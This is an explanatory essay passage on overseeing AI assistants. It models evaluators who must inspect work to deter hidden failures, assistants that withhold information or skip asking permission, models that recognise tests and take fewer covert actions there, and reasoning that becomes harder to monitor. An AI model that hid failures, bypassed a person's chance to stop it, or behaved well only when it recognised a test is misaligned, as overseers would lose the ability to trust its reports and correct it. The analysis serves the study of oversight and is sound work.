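The inspection game gives a rough estimate of how much the evaluator would have to examine to remove the incentive to hide failures. At 50% suspicion, hiding a failure raises its rating from −4 to −2, a gain of 2. Suppose she sometimes examines the computer itself and rates any hidden failure she finds at its true value of −5. A failure caught this way is rated only 1 lower than if it had not been hidden. If training averages her ratings, she has to examine 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, of the unclear cases. If she examined only 10%, she would have to rate each hidden failure she finds at −22, far below its true value.

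Developers could instead allow for what the evaluator can't see when they interpret her feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, and the method found the best policy in three. It didn't in the fourth, the installation example with 50% suspicion, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Developers therefore can't tell from the evaluator's choices how she values each of those two possibilities. The method also requires developers to know what she believes when she sees an incomplete log, and they would have to find that out from her.

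The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the assistant's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. She would know that a missing message from this assistant always means a hidden failure, and would rate it −5. But to learn the policy, she would have to observe a lot of the assistant's behaviour, which changes during training.

### Assistants that hide things for the user's benefit

An assistant can have a reason to hide information even when it wants exactly what the user wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant and a person who share the same goal but see different parts of the situation. It defines an action as interfering with observation if the person learns less from it than from another available action that has the same effect on everything else.

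In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software. It can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose three of the ten available versions are compatible. If she picks at random from the full list, she has a 30% chance of success. If the assistant removes the seven incompatible versions, she is certain to succeed. The best policy is therefore to hide accurate information about what is available.

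This appears to conflict with the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing a single action from a whole policy. If the user knows only that the assistant removed some versions, the shorter list gives her less information than the full one. If she knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can also tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the user and the assistant in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with observation, though individual actions within it may.

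The assistant has no need to interfere in this way if the user already knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her the rest. But messages take time to read and users can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even for assistants that can write to their users.

They also found two incentives that depend on how the user behaves. One arises when the assistant has to make later decisions for her and may need to learn what she prefers. If she always picks the option she likes best, without using her choice to send a message, the assistant can learn more by misrepresenting the options so that her choice reveals more. This incentive disappears when the two can communicate freely.

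The other incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth nothing, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual identifies the right setting and gives its value, while a summary only identifies it. In a standard model of human error, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. For one value of the model's error parameter, she picks correctly 98% of the time after reading the summary, because the right setting is worth 4 on average. After reading the manual, she picks correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. She averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Good's theorem doesn't apply because she doesn't always choose the best option.

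Emmons and colleagues then simulated a choice among five products about which the person and the assistant knew different things. When the assistant knew nothing extra, hiding products only reduced the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where hiding them concealed too much of what the person knew. The simulation doesn't show that real assistants hide things for good reasons. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

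An overseer who finds an entry missing from a list has to work out which kind of assistant she is dealing with. The omission can be useful information if she knows the assistant's policy, but otherwise it could mean anything.

### When an assistant bypasses the off switch

A system that defers to a person before acting lets that person observe the proposed action and stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide. If the robot is unsure what the human wants, and the human is rational and knows everything relevant, the robot has no incentive to bypass her.

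Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, change one assumption: each side may know something that the other doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has written is old-style or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two share these payoffs if the code runs:

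| User's system | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the user keeps the same rule, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Both therefore do better when the assistant doesn't ask about old-style code, even though the user is rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

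As with a single decision maker, better information never lowers the average payoff when both sides play as well as possible. But it can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always defer if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it should defer for only one of two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send limited messages can also make it defer less, but if it can tell the user everything it knows, there is always a best policy in which it defers every time.

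These results cover a single decision in which waiting doesn't reduce the payoff and the user and assistant have the same payoffs. Garber and colleagues warn that such payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. If the user also values the ability to stop the assistant, a policy with a higher payoff and fewer requests could be worse for her. An overseer can't treat more requests as proof that an assistant has become safer, or fewer as proof that it has become more dangerous.

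### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This shows that training can increase evaluation awareness, but a single run from more than a year ago doesn't provide an estimate for current models.

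Apollo Research and OpenAI also found evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave, since models took fewer covert actions when they recognised one. A low rate of misconduct in tests can therefore be partly a result of the testing.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, how much this weakens the test depends on which trials it recognises. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. If the model behaves well on the 20% it recognises, and the rest are representative of real use, only 240 trials are useful and the limit rises to 1.25%. If it recognises 90%, only 30 trials are useful and the limit is about 10%.

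The 20% of trials that the model recognises could also be the ones that matter most. Suppose only 60 of the 300 trials give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and it recognises all 60 because such opportunities look contrived. The overall recognition rate is still 20%, but the other 240 trials provide no evidence about what the model would do with a real opportunity. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the model recognises the tests in which it could misbehave, because an average over all tests could badly mislead her.

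### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this reasoning for signs of misconduct that don't appear in the answer, or signs that the model has recognised a test. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect these things from the reasoning. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability had declined.

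A decline can happen without concealment, for example if a model does more of its work without writing it down. Either way, the overseer has to read more to deter misconduct. Suppose reading the reasoning catches 80% of misconduct. With the earlier payoffs, she has to read it for 12.5% of outputs. If it catches only 40%, she has to read it for 25%. If it catches less than 10%, even reading all of it won't deter misconduct.

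Lang and colleagues' argument suggests that developers should be careful about training a model on what its reasoning looks like. If an evaluator sees only the written reasoning and rates it low whenever it mentions misconduct, training favours reasoning that doesn't mention it. The model may still misbehave, so the absence of such mentions would be weaker evidence of good behaviour than before the training.

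Lower monitorability also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. If the share of written reasoning that mentions a test falls from 20% to 5%, the overseer can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the model is recognising fewer tests or writing about them less.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. The payoffs for deploying or blocking it are the same as before. A test never fails a safe system. It exposes a dangerous one 90% of the time if the system doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does.

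| Chance that a dangerous system recognises the test | Chance that the system is dangerous after it passes | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.52 |
| 20% | 3.0% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 0 |

If dangerous systems recognise the test 50% of the time, it still catches nearly half of them, but it can't change this overseer's decision. She should block any system with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, and a system that passes is still above that threshold. The test stops being useful to her once dangerous systems recognise it about 39% of the time.

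She could use a more realistic test. For an AI agent, this might mean building files, messages and software tools that respond as real ones would, then having people check that nothing gives the test away. Suppose a simple test costs 0.05 and a dangerous system recognises it half of the time, while a realistic one costs 0.4 and a dangerous system recognises it 10% of the time. The simple test wouldn't be worth running even if it cost nothing, but the realistic one has a net value of 0.12.

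The most realistic test is real use, where the cost of observation includes any harm the system does. A limited release reduces the risk of harm but also makes rare faults less likely to appear.

The overseer also has to know how often the system recognises her test. If she believes the rate is 10% when it is 40%, she will deploy a system that passes, even though it has about a 4.9% chance of being dangerous and she should block it. Reading the system's reasoning can help her estimate the rate only if the system writes down what it recognises. Otherwise, she has to observe the system in both tests and real use and compare its behaviour.
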